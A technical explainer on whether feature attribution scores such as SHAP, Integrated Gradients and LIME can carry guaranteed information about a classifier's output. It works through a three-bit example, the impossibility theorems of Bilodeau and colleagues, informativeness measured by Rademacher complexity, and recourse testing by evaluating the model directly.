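# Guarantees for feature attribution: what it would take to certify that an explanation carries information about a classifier's output

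## What a feature attribution says and what a guarantee about it could mean

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, an attribution method returns a score for each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, word of a text or column of a patient record. The score is supposed to reflect how much that part mattered for the output. Researchers have applied such methods to clinical trials, alerts in intensive care, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022).

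Feature attribution is appealing because it can reveal that a classifier has picked up an accident of its dataset. For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, which reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The paper's attribution method, LIME, gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

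In that case anyone could confirm the finding by counting words. Usually there is no such check, and the user has to trust that the scores reflect something real about the model. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object that most methods rest on heuristics without theoretical guarantees, so nobody can verify their successes. Whether a guarantee is possible depends a good deal on what it is meant to guarantee.

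### Classifiers, features and scores

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a class or a number that determines the class. Each xi is a feature. An attribution assigns a score to every feature. Another kind of explanation selects a subset of the input's features and gives their values. Either kind is post-hoc if it explains a classifier that was trained without regard to being explained.

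Four attribution methods come up again and again:

- The gradient consists of the partial derivatives of f at x, so each score is the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (a black image, say) to x, and multiplies each average by xi − x′i.
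- LIME queries the classifier on perturbed copies of x with some features switched off, and fits a linear function to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to x. The coefficients are the scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and gives each one its Shapley value, the average change in the expected output when that feature's value becomes known.

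Integrated Gradients compares an input with a baseline because the gradient at the input can be zero even when the output differs from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of x = 0 returns 1, the full difference in output between the two points.

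The four methods have different origins, but *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including versions of all four, approximate the classifier near x with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

### The Shapley value, worked on three bits

To compute Shapley values one needs a value function v(S), which gives the output one expects when one knows only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is then

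φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once S is known. The first is the probability that, if the d features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a classifier computes f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) on three binary features, and all eight inputs are equally likely. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where f = 1. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average of f over the inputs that agree with (1,1,1) on S. Three of the eight inputs have output 1, so v(∅) = 3/8. The other values are v(1) = 3/4, v(2) = v(3) = 1/2, v(12) = v(13) = 1, v(23) = 1/2 and v(123) = 1.

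The three features can be added in six orders. Feature x1 raises the expected output from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 3/8, in the two orders that start with it, and adds 1/2 in the other four. Its average contribution is 11/24. Feature x2 adds 1/8 in the two orders that start with it and 1/4 in the order x1, x2, x3. It adds nothing in the remaining three, because x3 comes before it and makes it redundant. Its average is 2/24, and by symmetry x3 also gets 2/24.

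The scores sum to 15/24 = 5/8, which is the output 1 minus the average output 3/8. The completeness axiom requires attribution scores to add up to the output minus its average over a baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove the stronger result that, once the value function is fixed, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that sums correctly, gives absent features nothing, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. These conditions are rules for dividing a quantity fairly and do not cover what a user may infer from the division.

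They also do not specify the value function. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, which accounts for correlations in the data, and then simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the most widely used software implements a marginal version, which draws the missing features independently of the known ones. The two versions agree for three independent bits but generally differ when features are dependent.

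The other methods give different scores for the same f and input. Gradients require a function of real-valued inputs, so we use f(x) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3), which equals the logical formula on all eight binary inputs. For LIME, we use the simplest case, a linear fit that weights all eight inputs equally.

| Method | Point of comparison | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | average over the eight inputs | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
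| Integrated Gradients | baseline (0,0,0) | 16/24 | 4/24 | 4/24 |
| LIME, equal weights | linear fit to the eight inputs | 18/24 | 6/24 | 6/24 |
| Gradient | inputs next to (1,1,1) | 24/24 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct by their own definitions, so a proof that "the scores are correct" would tell us little. The gradient for x2 is zero because x3 = 1 already satisfies the OR, so changing x2 alone has no effect. SHAP gives x2 a positive score because x2 = 1 makes the output 1 more likely when x3 is unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from cases like this that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask authors to report the baseline and the value function along with the scores.

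### Precision, entropy and mutual information

Sets of selected features can be evaluated more directly. The precision of a set is the probability that a random input with the same values for those features gets the same class as the explained input. In the three-bit example, x1 = 1 has precision 3/4. The pair x1 = x2 = 1 has precision 1 and is a sufficient set because it fixes the output regardless of x3.

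Entropy measures uncertainty about the class in bits. If class 1 has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

which is 0 when the class is certain and 1 when both classes are equally likely. Before one sees any feature, p = 3/8 and the entropy is 0.954 bits. After x1 = 1 it is 0.811 bits, and after x1 = x2 = 1 it is 0.

Seeing x2 = 1 alone raises the probability of class 1 from 3/8 to 1/2. The feature is therefore evidence for the class that f returns, and its SHAP score is rightly positive. But the entropy also rises, to 1 bit, so a person guessing the class would be less sure than before. Even in a function this small, a feature can be evidence for the output while increasing uncertainty about it.

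Mutual information is the reduction in the output's entropy from observing a feature, averaged over the feature's values. Observing x2 = 1 gives a reduction of −0.046 bits, which means the entropy increases. The average over both values of x2 is 0.049 bits, and this average is positive for any feature that is not independent of the output. For x1 the average is 0.549 bits.

Wäldchen and colleagues average over explained inputs instead. For each input y a feature selector M picks some features, and they compute how much those features reduce the entropy of the class. In their setting the class is the true label of the data; here the output of f can stand in for it. They prove that

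average mutual information ≥ H(class) − H(average precision).

The bound is useful because it turns precision, a frequency, into a statement about information. In the three-bit example, suppose the selector picks one feature per input, always one with the highest precision. For the four inputs with x1 = 0 it picks x1 = 0, which determines the class. For the three inputs with output 1 it picks x1 = 1, with precision 3/4. For (1,0,0) it can pick x2 = 0, also with precision 3/4. The average precision is 7/8, so the bound guarantees at least 0.954 − 0.544 = 0.410 bits. The true figure is 0.549 bits. Some gap is expected because the bound uses only the average precision and ignores that half of the inputs get a feature with precision 1.

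### Three meanings of "information about the output"

So far, "information" has meant that the selected features predict the class. An observer who sees only that x1 = x2 = 1 can name the output of f. Precision and mutual information measure information in this sense.

Günther and colleagues instead define informativeness relative to a model class, the set of functions that the classifier is known to belong to. They assume that the user already knows the classifier's output at the explained input. An explanation is informative if it rules out enough of the remaining functions to strictly lower the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

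There are 256 functions from three bits to {0,1}, and 128 of them return 1 at (1,1,1). Learning that x1 = x2 = 1 is a sufficient set leaves 64 of these. Learning instead that x1 = 1 has precision 3/4 leaves only 48, although x1 = 1 is the worse predictor of the class. Learning the three SHAP scores leaves only f itself. Judged by how many functions they rule out, the SHAP scores are the best of these explanations.

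That conclusion depends on the model class. Suppose the model may return any real number, as a scoring function does before thresholding. Let g return 1 at (1,1,1), 8/3 at (1,0,0), −1/3 at (0,1,0) and at (0,0,1), and 0 at the other four inputs. Its SHAP scores at (1,1,1) are again 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24, and its output there is again 1. Infinitely many other functions share these scores and this output at (1,1,1).

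Users often want an explanation to tell them how the output would change if a feature changed. If x2 goes from 1 to 0 and the other features stay the same, the output of f does not change, but the output of g falls from 1 to 0. Someone who sees only the SHAP scores cannot tell which of these would happen.

Bilodeau and colleagues study information in this sense. Their examples are recourse, where a loan applicant asks whether a higher credit score would help, and spurious features, where a developer asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease. They treat each question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls with the feature. The user must decide from the attribution alone, and the test is judged by its result on the least favourable model under each hypothesis. They prove that for rich model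 classes, users of SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing by this standard.

Work on guarantees divides along the same lines. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can be used to answer questions about change, and Günther and colleagues ask which functions an explanation excludes. Wäldchen and colleagues bound how well selected features predict the class. Logical proofs that a few features fix the output also concern prediction, as do methods that fill in missing features from a model of the data. Stability certificates are weaker, guaranteeing only that an explanation holds up under small changes. Some of the apparent conflict between "no guarantee is possible" and "here is a guarantee" arises because the two claims concern different properties, but some conflict remains even after accounting for this.

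### What a guarantee has to name

The claim "x1 = 1 is 75% informative about the output" can be guaranteed only once we specify what the 75% measures, because "informative" could refer to more than one quantity. The claim is true of f if the 75% is precision, but the reduction in entropy is only 0.143 bits, or 15% of the original uncertainty.

A guarantee must also specify which inputs it covers. A precision of 3/4 for x1 = 1 applies only to the half of inputs with x1 = 1. Rules with higher precision often cover fewer inputs. For example, x1 = x2 = 1 has perfect precision but covers a quarter of inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues show that if a selector has average precision P, then for any δ the selected features have precision above 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − (1 − P)/δ of explained inputs. With P = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, precision is above 0.9 on at least 90% of explained inputs. The result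 guarantees nothing about the remaining inputs and does not identify them.

A guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data or the model. In the three-bit example, the precisions, entropies, mutual information and SHAP scores are calculated for independent, uniform bits, and most of them would change if x1 and x2 tended to agree. Günther and colleagues make an assumption about the model when they fix a model class. Users can often check assumptions about the model more easily than assumptions about the data, because a developer knows whether the classifier is a tree of depth three, while hardly anyone knows the distribution of medical images.

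Finally, the guarantee needs a level of confidence. With eight inputs, one can list every case and be certain. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible values, so in general one has to estimate precision from random samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, shows that 738 draws suffice to get within 0.05 of the true precision with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. The 95% accounts only for sampling error. It does not cover the error from sampling the wrong distribution, which more draws will not correct.

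## Why standard attribution scores can fail to answer questions about a model

The theorem that users of SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing applies to every attribution method with the same two formal properties. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore argue that a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would improve her chances should state the question precisely and then evaluate the model on altered inputs, instead of using attribution scores.

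### Answering a question from the scores alone

Suppose the applicant can change feature xj by at most δ. Under the null hypothesis H0, raising xj within that range does not raise the output. Under the alternative H1 it does. She sees the attribution for her input and nothing else about the model, and she follows some decision rule that turns the attribution into an answer. The rule may involve a coin toss. Two numbers describe how good it is:

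- specificity is the probability that she correctly answers H0, for the model in H0 on which the rule does worst;
- sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers H1, for the model in H1 on which the rule does worst.

A user who ignores the attribution and answers H1 with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1 for any p. A perfect rule has a sum of 2, and any useful attribution should allow a sum above 1.

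Judging a rule by its worst model is strict. A deterministic rule that is right for all but one of the models in H0 still has specificity 0. This strictness is justified because the applicant does not know which model she faces, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

### Two axioms and two assumptions

One of the two properties is completeness, which fixes the sum of the scores. The other, linearity, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gd(xd). The score of feature j must then be the score that gj would get on its own. Together the axioms leave no freedom for such models:

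φj = gj(xj) − average of gj over the baseline.

SHAP satisfies both axioms, as does Integrated Gradients, whether it uses a single baseline input or averages over many. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The first assumption is that the baseline puts some probability on values of the feature more than δ away from xj. Otherwise, the average in the formula would depend only on how the model behaves near x. The second assumption is that the model class contains functions that agree within δ of x and differ beyond it. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions.

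Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues then applies to any two hypotheses that restrict the model only within δ of x. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Because the bound covers every rule, a better threshold or a clever combination of all d scores does not help.

### A worked case with one feature

Suppose a model f has one input u, the baseline is uniform on (−1, 1), and the input to explain is x = 0.1 with δ = 0.2. The neighbourhood runs from −0.1 to 0.3 and contains a fifth of the baseline's probability. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients averaged over the baseline both return f(0.1) minus the average of f.

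If the user knows that f is a straight line through the origin, she can answer her question from the score. The score is 0.1 for f(u) = u and −0.1 for f(u) = −u, so its sign gives the direction.

Now let f equal u − 0.1 inside the neighbourhood only. Beyond each end, let it return to zero over the next 0.2 and stay there. This function rises through zero at x, and the area above zero on the right cancels the area below zero on the left, so its average and its score are both 0. The function −f falls through zero at x, and its average and score are also 0. The user therefore sees the same score and the same output whether the model rises or falls at x.

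Changes outside the neighbourhood can push the score to any value. For example, adding a triangular bump of height 5 between −1 and −0.6 to the rising function raises its average by 0.5 and lowers the score to −0.5, without changing the function in the neighbourhood. Adding an equally deep dip to the falling function gives it a score of +0.5.

| Function | Slope at 0.1 | Output at 0.1 | Average | Score |
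|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −u | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| rising, then back to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| falling, then back to zero | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rising, with a distant bump | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| falling, with a distant dip | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these functions is exotic. The third has four bends, and a network with four hidden ReLU units computes it exactly.

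The theorem's inequality follows from the fact that both functions have score 0. Any decision rule receives the same score for each, so it answers "rising" with the same probability p for both. It is therefore right about the rising function with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. The rule's worst-case probability of being right can be no higher than p for rising functions and 1 − p for falling ones.

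### From one feature to many

Theorem 3.4 extends the construction to d features. For any behaviour near x that a hypothesis requires, and any choice of d scores, the class contains a function with both. Sums of one-feature functions gj illustrate this. Fixing each gj within δ of xj determines the model's behaviour near x. The score of feature j is gj(xj) minus the average of gj, and that average also depends on gj outside the neighbourhood, where it is still free. Raising or lowering gj there changes only the score of feature j. All d scores can therefore be set independently, so a model in H0 and a model in H1 can have identical attributions.

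The scores fail here because they mix the model's behaviour near x, which the applicant asked about, with its behaviour across the whole baseline, which enters through the average. When the model class is small, as with straight lines, these two behaviours constrain each other, and one can work back from the score to the slope. In a rich class they can vary independently, so the score no longer determines the slope near x.

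### How often the scores mislead

Theorem 3.3 shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Bilodeau and colleagues give their first evidence that such cases don't have to be built by hand in Proposition 3.10. It shows that for a simple class of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof relies on a baseline with mean zero, a condition missing from the proposition's statement.

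Quadratics show why this is plausible. Take f(u) = au + bu² with the same baseline and input as before. The slope at 0.1 is a + 0.2b, but the score is 0.1a − 0.323b, because the average of u² over the baseline is 1/3. With a = b = 1, the slope is 1.2 and the score is −0.22. If a and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope and score have opposite signs in 47% of cases. So in this class, for an input close to the baseline's mean, the sign of the score is nearly useless for predicting the sign of the slope.

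The second answer comes from experiments on eight datasets, some tabular and some of images. The team trained ten networks on each dataset, explained 20 test inputs, and used the attributions to answer questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

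The recourse half of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test takes the sign of the score at face value. For a linear model, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) sets out, the SHAP score of feature j is

wj × (xj − average of xj),

where wj is the feature's weight. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income even if more income always helps. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, the raw sign is wrong for half of all applicants, and SHAP would score at chance on a perfectly linear model. Yet anyone who knows the average income can divide it out and recover the weight exactly. Near-chance recourse results can therefore come from a naive reading of the scores, and they do not by themselves show that the scores lack the information. It is also no surprise that gradients did better, since the gradient of a linear model is the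 weight itself.

This objection does not apply to the theorem, because the theorem covers every decision rule, including one that corrects for the average. It also does not apply to the spurious-feature task, which does not involve direction. The poor results on images need another explanation, because gradients failed there too.

### Other results of the same kind

Several other papers prove that attributions cannot have two desirable properties at once. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that for piecewise linear models, no attribution can in general both depend only on the linear piece containing x and let one recover the output. A linear piece in d dimensions has d weights and an intercept, one more number than an attribution has. In their example, f equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1 and 3x1 + x2 when both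 are greater than 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives the scores (10, 6) at the input (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). x1 has three times the weight of x2 at both inputs, but the ranking flips because, as in the one-feature case, the scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, drop the axioms and consider every possible attribution method. They require the attribution to point towards a change that the user can make and that improves the output enough, and to vary continuously with the input. For some continuous models, no method does both. Let f(x) = x², and suppose a user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by 0.5. If x is below −0.25, only moving left achieves this, and if x is above 0.25, only moving right does. In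 between, both work. A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though either would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning the set of all good directions instead of a single one. They also prove that the conflict disappears when the inputs with the preferred class form a convex set, because each user then has a unique nearest point in it.

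*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats attribution methods as local approximations of a model and derives a "no free lunch" theorem from this. If a simple function approximates the model well in one neighbourhood of x, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the class of simple functions. That distance is zero when the model is simple, and one explanation can then be right everywhere.

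According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when two features are collinear, models of nearly equal quality must rank them in opposite orders. In its example, income can have the highest SHAP score for a decision in about half of 20 retrainings, and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. This is a problem for anyone using the scores to learn about the data, but each ranking may still be accurate for its own model. The preprint also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity are incompatible, when SHAP has both properties.

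### What can be said for the scores

The theorem is a worst-case result about a rich class of models. People don't train models to be flat almost everywhere with a zigzag around one applicant, and real networks might be regular enough for the scores to work. A guarantee for those networks would depend on their regularity, which someone would have to establish. Günther and colleagues count the theorem as support for their conjecture that only simple functions have useful explanations at every input. The theorem and the conjecture are compatible with SHAP working well in practice on some models, but not with a proof that it works for models in general.

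Another reply is that SHAP scores are correct for what they measure, which is how far each feature moves the output from its average. In the worked case, 0 is the right score for both functions because both have exactly their average output at x. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) makes this quantity more precise using the functional ANOVA, a classical statistical method that splits a function into an average, an effect for each feature and an effect for each combination of features. Under suitable assumptions, such as independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect that includes it.

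The function x1 AND (x2 OR x3) illustrates this. At (1,1,1), with uniform bits, x2 has an individual effect of 1/8. It shares a joint effect of 1/8 with x1 and one of −1/8 with x3, and all three features share an effect of −1/8. The score of x2 is therefore 1/8 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/24 = 2/24. The joint effect with x3 is negative because either x2 or x3 is enough to satisfy the OR, but the total score doesn't show this.

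*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats a SHAP score as a summary of a function, much as a mean is a summary of a distribution. It defines a "statistic of a function" as any rule that maps a function, a data distribution and an input to a few numbers. A mean is useful even though very different distributions can share it, but it can't show whether a distribution has two peaks. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* similarly objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should avoid explanation methods until their targets are perfectly defined. It accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. This is a fair defence of using SHAP to explore a model, and Bilodeau and colleagues need not disagree. But it does not help the loan applicant, because her question is about a change to her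 own input.

SHAP scores can also support a guarantee about a different question: whether a feature can be safely discarded. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many inputs and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is safe provided that the scores are both computed and averaged over an extended distribution, in which the features are independent of one another.

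The one-feature case shows why this does not contradict Theorem 3.3. A score of 0 at x = 0.1 does not determine the slope, but if the score is 0 at every input, then f equals its average everywhere and is therefore constant. The scores at all inputs together provide information that the score at one input does not, but this information is about the whole model and offers no recourse to an individual.

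### Evaluating the model directly

In the worked case, two evaluations distinguish the functions that SHAP could not. The rising function outputs −0.2 at an input of −0.1 and 0.2 at an input of 0.3, while the falling function outputs 0.2 and −0.2 at the same inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, since repeated evaluations of the model can outperform much more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task. The approach needs no access to the model's internals, and SHAP and LIME already evaluate the model many times to compute their scores.

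The paper's Theorem 5.1 gives the approach a guarantee. It covers a model whose output is positive for the preferred class and a user who can change each of d features by up to δ. The appendix proves a version in which the test draws random inputs from those the user can reach and returns "recourse exists" if the output is above 0 for any of them. The informal version in the main text requires an output above a positive threshold.

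If no recourse exists, the test never claims that it does, so its specificity is 1. Sensitivity needs an assumption about the model. Suppose that some input in the neighbourhood has an output of at least m, and that the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any feature. Then the output is also positive for all inputs within m/L of the good one. If this region lies wholly inside the neighbourhood, a random draw hits it with probability

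r = (m / Lδ)^d,

and n draws miss it every time with probability (1 − r)^n. For ten features and m/Lδ = 0.4, r is about 1 in 9,500, and about 22,000 draws give a sensitivity of 90%. This is in line with the figure of roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten features that Bilodeau and colleagues give. On a small network that takes seconds.

The proof does not cover the case where the best input sits in a corner of the neighbourhood, which happens whenever the user gains by changing every feature as far as she can. Only half of the region around that input then lies inside the neighbourhood along each feature, so the hit rate falls by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. The same sensitivity then requires about 22 million draws.

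A regular grid avoids this. If each feature takes three values, xj and the points two-thirds of δ on either side of it, every input in the neighbourhood is within δ/3 of a grid point. When m/Lδ = 0.4, that is close enough to guarantee a positive output at the grid point nearest to the good input. Ten features need 3^10 = 59,049 evaluations, corners included, with no chance of error.

With either random draws or a grid, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. If the applicant asks about her debt alone, three evaluations are enough under the same assumptions, however many other features the model has. For an image in which every pixel may vary, neither method is feasible.

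The guarantee also depends on L, the bound on how quickly the model's output can change, which the user of a black-box model does not normally know. L is needed only for a negative answer. Without it, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a narrow region between the sampled points where the model outputs the preferred class. Anyone can check a positive answer without L by running the model again on the altered input that the test found.

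## When an explanation narrows down what the model could be

The value of an explanation of a single output depends on what the user already knows about the model, as does ruling out recourse. Günther and colleagues find that most explanations add information only if the user already knows that the model is simple.

### The functions that remain

Let F be the model class, f the model and x the explained input. The user first sees the output f(x) and then the explanation. This leaves two sets of candidates:

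- F_predict contains the functions in F that return f(x) at x;
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct at x.

An explanation is non-trivial if it excludes at least one function from F_predict. An explanation invented without looking at the model excludes no functions. Repeating the output f(x) also excludes none, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

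An explanation that excludes only a few functions may still be useless. Suppose the user knows that the model is a decision tree of depth 3, which splits on one feature at a time and returns a constant in each region. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the splits. A zero gradient at x excludes only the trees with a split exactly at x, and moving that split slightly gives a tree that behaves almost identically. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

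### Rademacher complexity

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions, draw n random inputs z1, …, zn from the data distribution and toss a fair coin for each to get a label σi of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that fits these labels best, and average over all samples and labels:

R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σi g(zi) ].

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1, and a set reaches 1 if it can fit every labelling of almost every sample. A single function has complexity 0 because random labels favour neither sign of its output. An explanation is informative for a given n if

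R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

Learning theory normally uses this quantity to bound a model's error on new data. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) uses it to bound test error in terms of the complexity of the local explanations. Günther and colleagues use the quantity only to compare what the user knows before and after the explanation.

The three-bit function x1 AND (x2 OR x3), with its two classes written as +1 and −1, is small enough that we can compute everything. For n = 1, the complexity is the share of inputs whose class the user cannot yet tell. A coin flip labels the drawn input +1 or −1, and the remaining function that fits best scores +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the remaining functions disagree at that input, one of them always matches, so the average score is 1. If they agree, they match half the time, so the average score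 is 0.

| Known besides the output at (1,1,1) | Functions left | R_1 | R_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 128 | 0.875 | 0.820 |
| x1 = 1 has precision 3/4 | 48 | 0.875 | 0.797 |
| x1 = x2 = 1 is a sufficient set | 64 | 0.750 | 0.703 |
| the three SHAP scores | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The precision of x1 = 1 leaves fewer functions than the sufficient set does, but the set of them is more complex. A precision of 3/4 means that exactly one of the other three inputs with x1 = 1 belongs to the other class. The user cannot tell which one, so R_1 stays the same. R_2 falls because no remaining function puts two of those three inputs in the other class. The same explanation can therefore be uninformative for n = 1 and informative for n = 2, which is why several of the propositions below require n to be large enough.

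### Why a gradient excludes so little

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at x is not informative for any n if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and returns values between −1 and 1. They assume that the input space is closed and bounded, that the data distribution has a positive density on it, and that x is not on its edge.

The proof takes any sample and any function g in F_predict. Because the distribution has a density, the sample almost surely doesn't include x, so some small ball around x contains no sample points. The proof then replaces g with the true model f in the inner half of the ball, leaves g unchanged outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. The new function has the same gradient as f at x, so it belongs to F_explain, and it fits the labels exactly as well as g. The best fit is therefore the same in both sets for almost every sample,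 and so is the complexity.

A small change to a function near x can change its gradient there a lot. For example, a bump less than 0.05 high, confined to a ball of radius 0.01 around x, can give a flat function a slope of 5 at x. The gradient rules out most functions, since they have a different slope at x, but for each function it rules out, it allows another that is identical outside an arbitrarily small ball around x.

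The result also holds for the class of all polynomials with values between −1 and 1, because a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite sample and any gradient. It even holds for functions that stay within ε of a straight line, because tiny steep wiggles can give them any slope at x.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to x, and Günther and colleagues leave this case open. The same construction works for a single baseline and at least two features. The path is a straight line that almost never contains a sample point, so one can replace g by f inside a thin tube around it.

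Any other measure of complexity computed from the functions' values on a random sample is also the same for both sets, because both sets produce the same values. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) discusses one such measure, offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a quadratic term.

### What makes gradients informative

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for every n if all functions in the model class have gradients no larger than α that change by at most β per unit of distance. The limit on change is needed because a gradient of bounded size could still swing from one extreme to the other over an arbitrarily short distance. Polynomials with bounded degree and bounded coefficients meet both conditions on a bounded input space. For linear functions, β = 0, and the output and gradient at x determine the whole function.

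If β is known, we can also use the gradient at x to bound the output at other inputs. At a distance t from x, the output differs from the straight-line prediction by at most βt²/2. If the slope is 1 and β is 0.5, moving 0.4 in that direction raises the output by between 0.36 and 0.44. Similarly, if the loan applicant can raise a feature by at most δ, and the output has slope s in that feature, then raising it is certain to raise the output whenever s is greater than βδ.

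ReLU networks generally do not satisfy the condition for any β, because their gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet. Gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the user knows in advance where the pieces lie, but users rarely know this for a trained network.

Alternatively, the provider can add information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient that comes with a radius r, a rate β, and an assurance that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance within r of x. This explanation is informative even if the user otherwise knows only that the gradient is no larger than α, provided that the ball of radius r around x lies inside the input space. Part of the information comes from the assurance itself, which rules out every function whose gradient changes faster than β within that ball. Unlike certificates that selected features stay selected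 under small changes, this assurance concerns how the gradient varies across inputs.

The user must trust the assurance or find a way to check it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors, or groups of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and test them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries required. Pooling is difficult because few people are close to any given applicant on every feature. If ten features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only about one person in ten million lies within 0.1 of the applicant on all ten. An auditor who can choose her own queries can look for a violation near x, but, as with recourse, finding none proves nothing without further assumptions.

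### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Günther and colleagues call it strong if it is the nearest such input and weak if it is any such input. A weak counterfactual is not informative when the model class is rich enough to fit any finite sample, because it only adds one more point to fit. They prove this for trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions, assuming only that the data distribution has a density.

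A counterfactual can narrow down the model more when the model comes from a simpler model class. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting the counterfactual can take up a leaf required to fit some sample. If the model is Lipschitz (its output changes by at most L per unit of distance) and the user also learns the output at the counterfactual, the user can tell how the model classifies every input in a region around it. For example, with L = 2 and an output of −0.3 at the counterfactual, every input within 0.15 of it is classified the same way.

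A strong counterfactual determines the class of every input in a region around x, even with no restrictions on the model. If the nearest input with a different class is 0.2 away, every input closer than that has the same class as x. Practical algorithms, however, search for a nearby input with a different class without proving it is the nearest, so in general they return weak counterfactuals.

### Anchors and SHAP on decision trees

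An anchor is a rule that x satisfies, such as "income of at least 30,000 and debt below 5,000", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x. If the precision is below 1, an anchor is not informative for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can put the permitted exceptions into tiny leaves around the sample points that need the other label. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this, so the anchor becomes informative. An anchor with precision 1 is informative at any depth, as long as the rule covers a positive share of inputs. For continuous features, the rule must allow a range of values, because a single exact value covers a share of zero.

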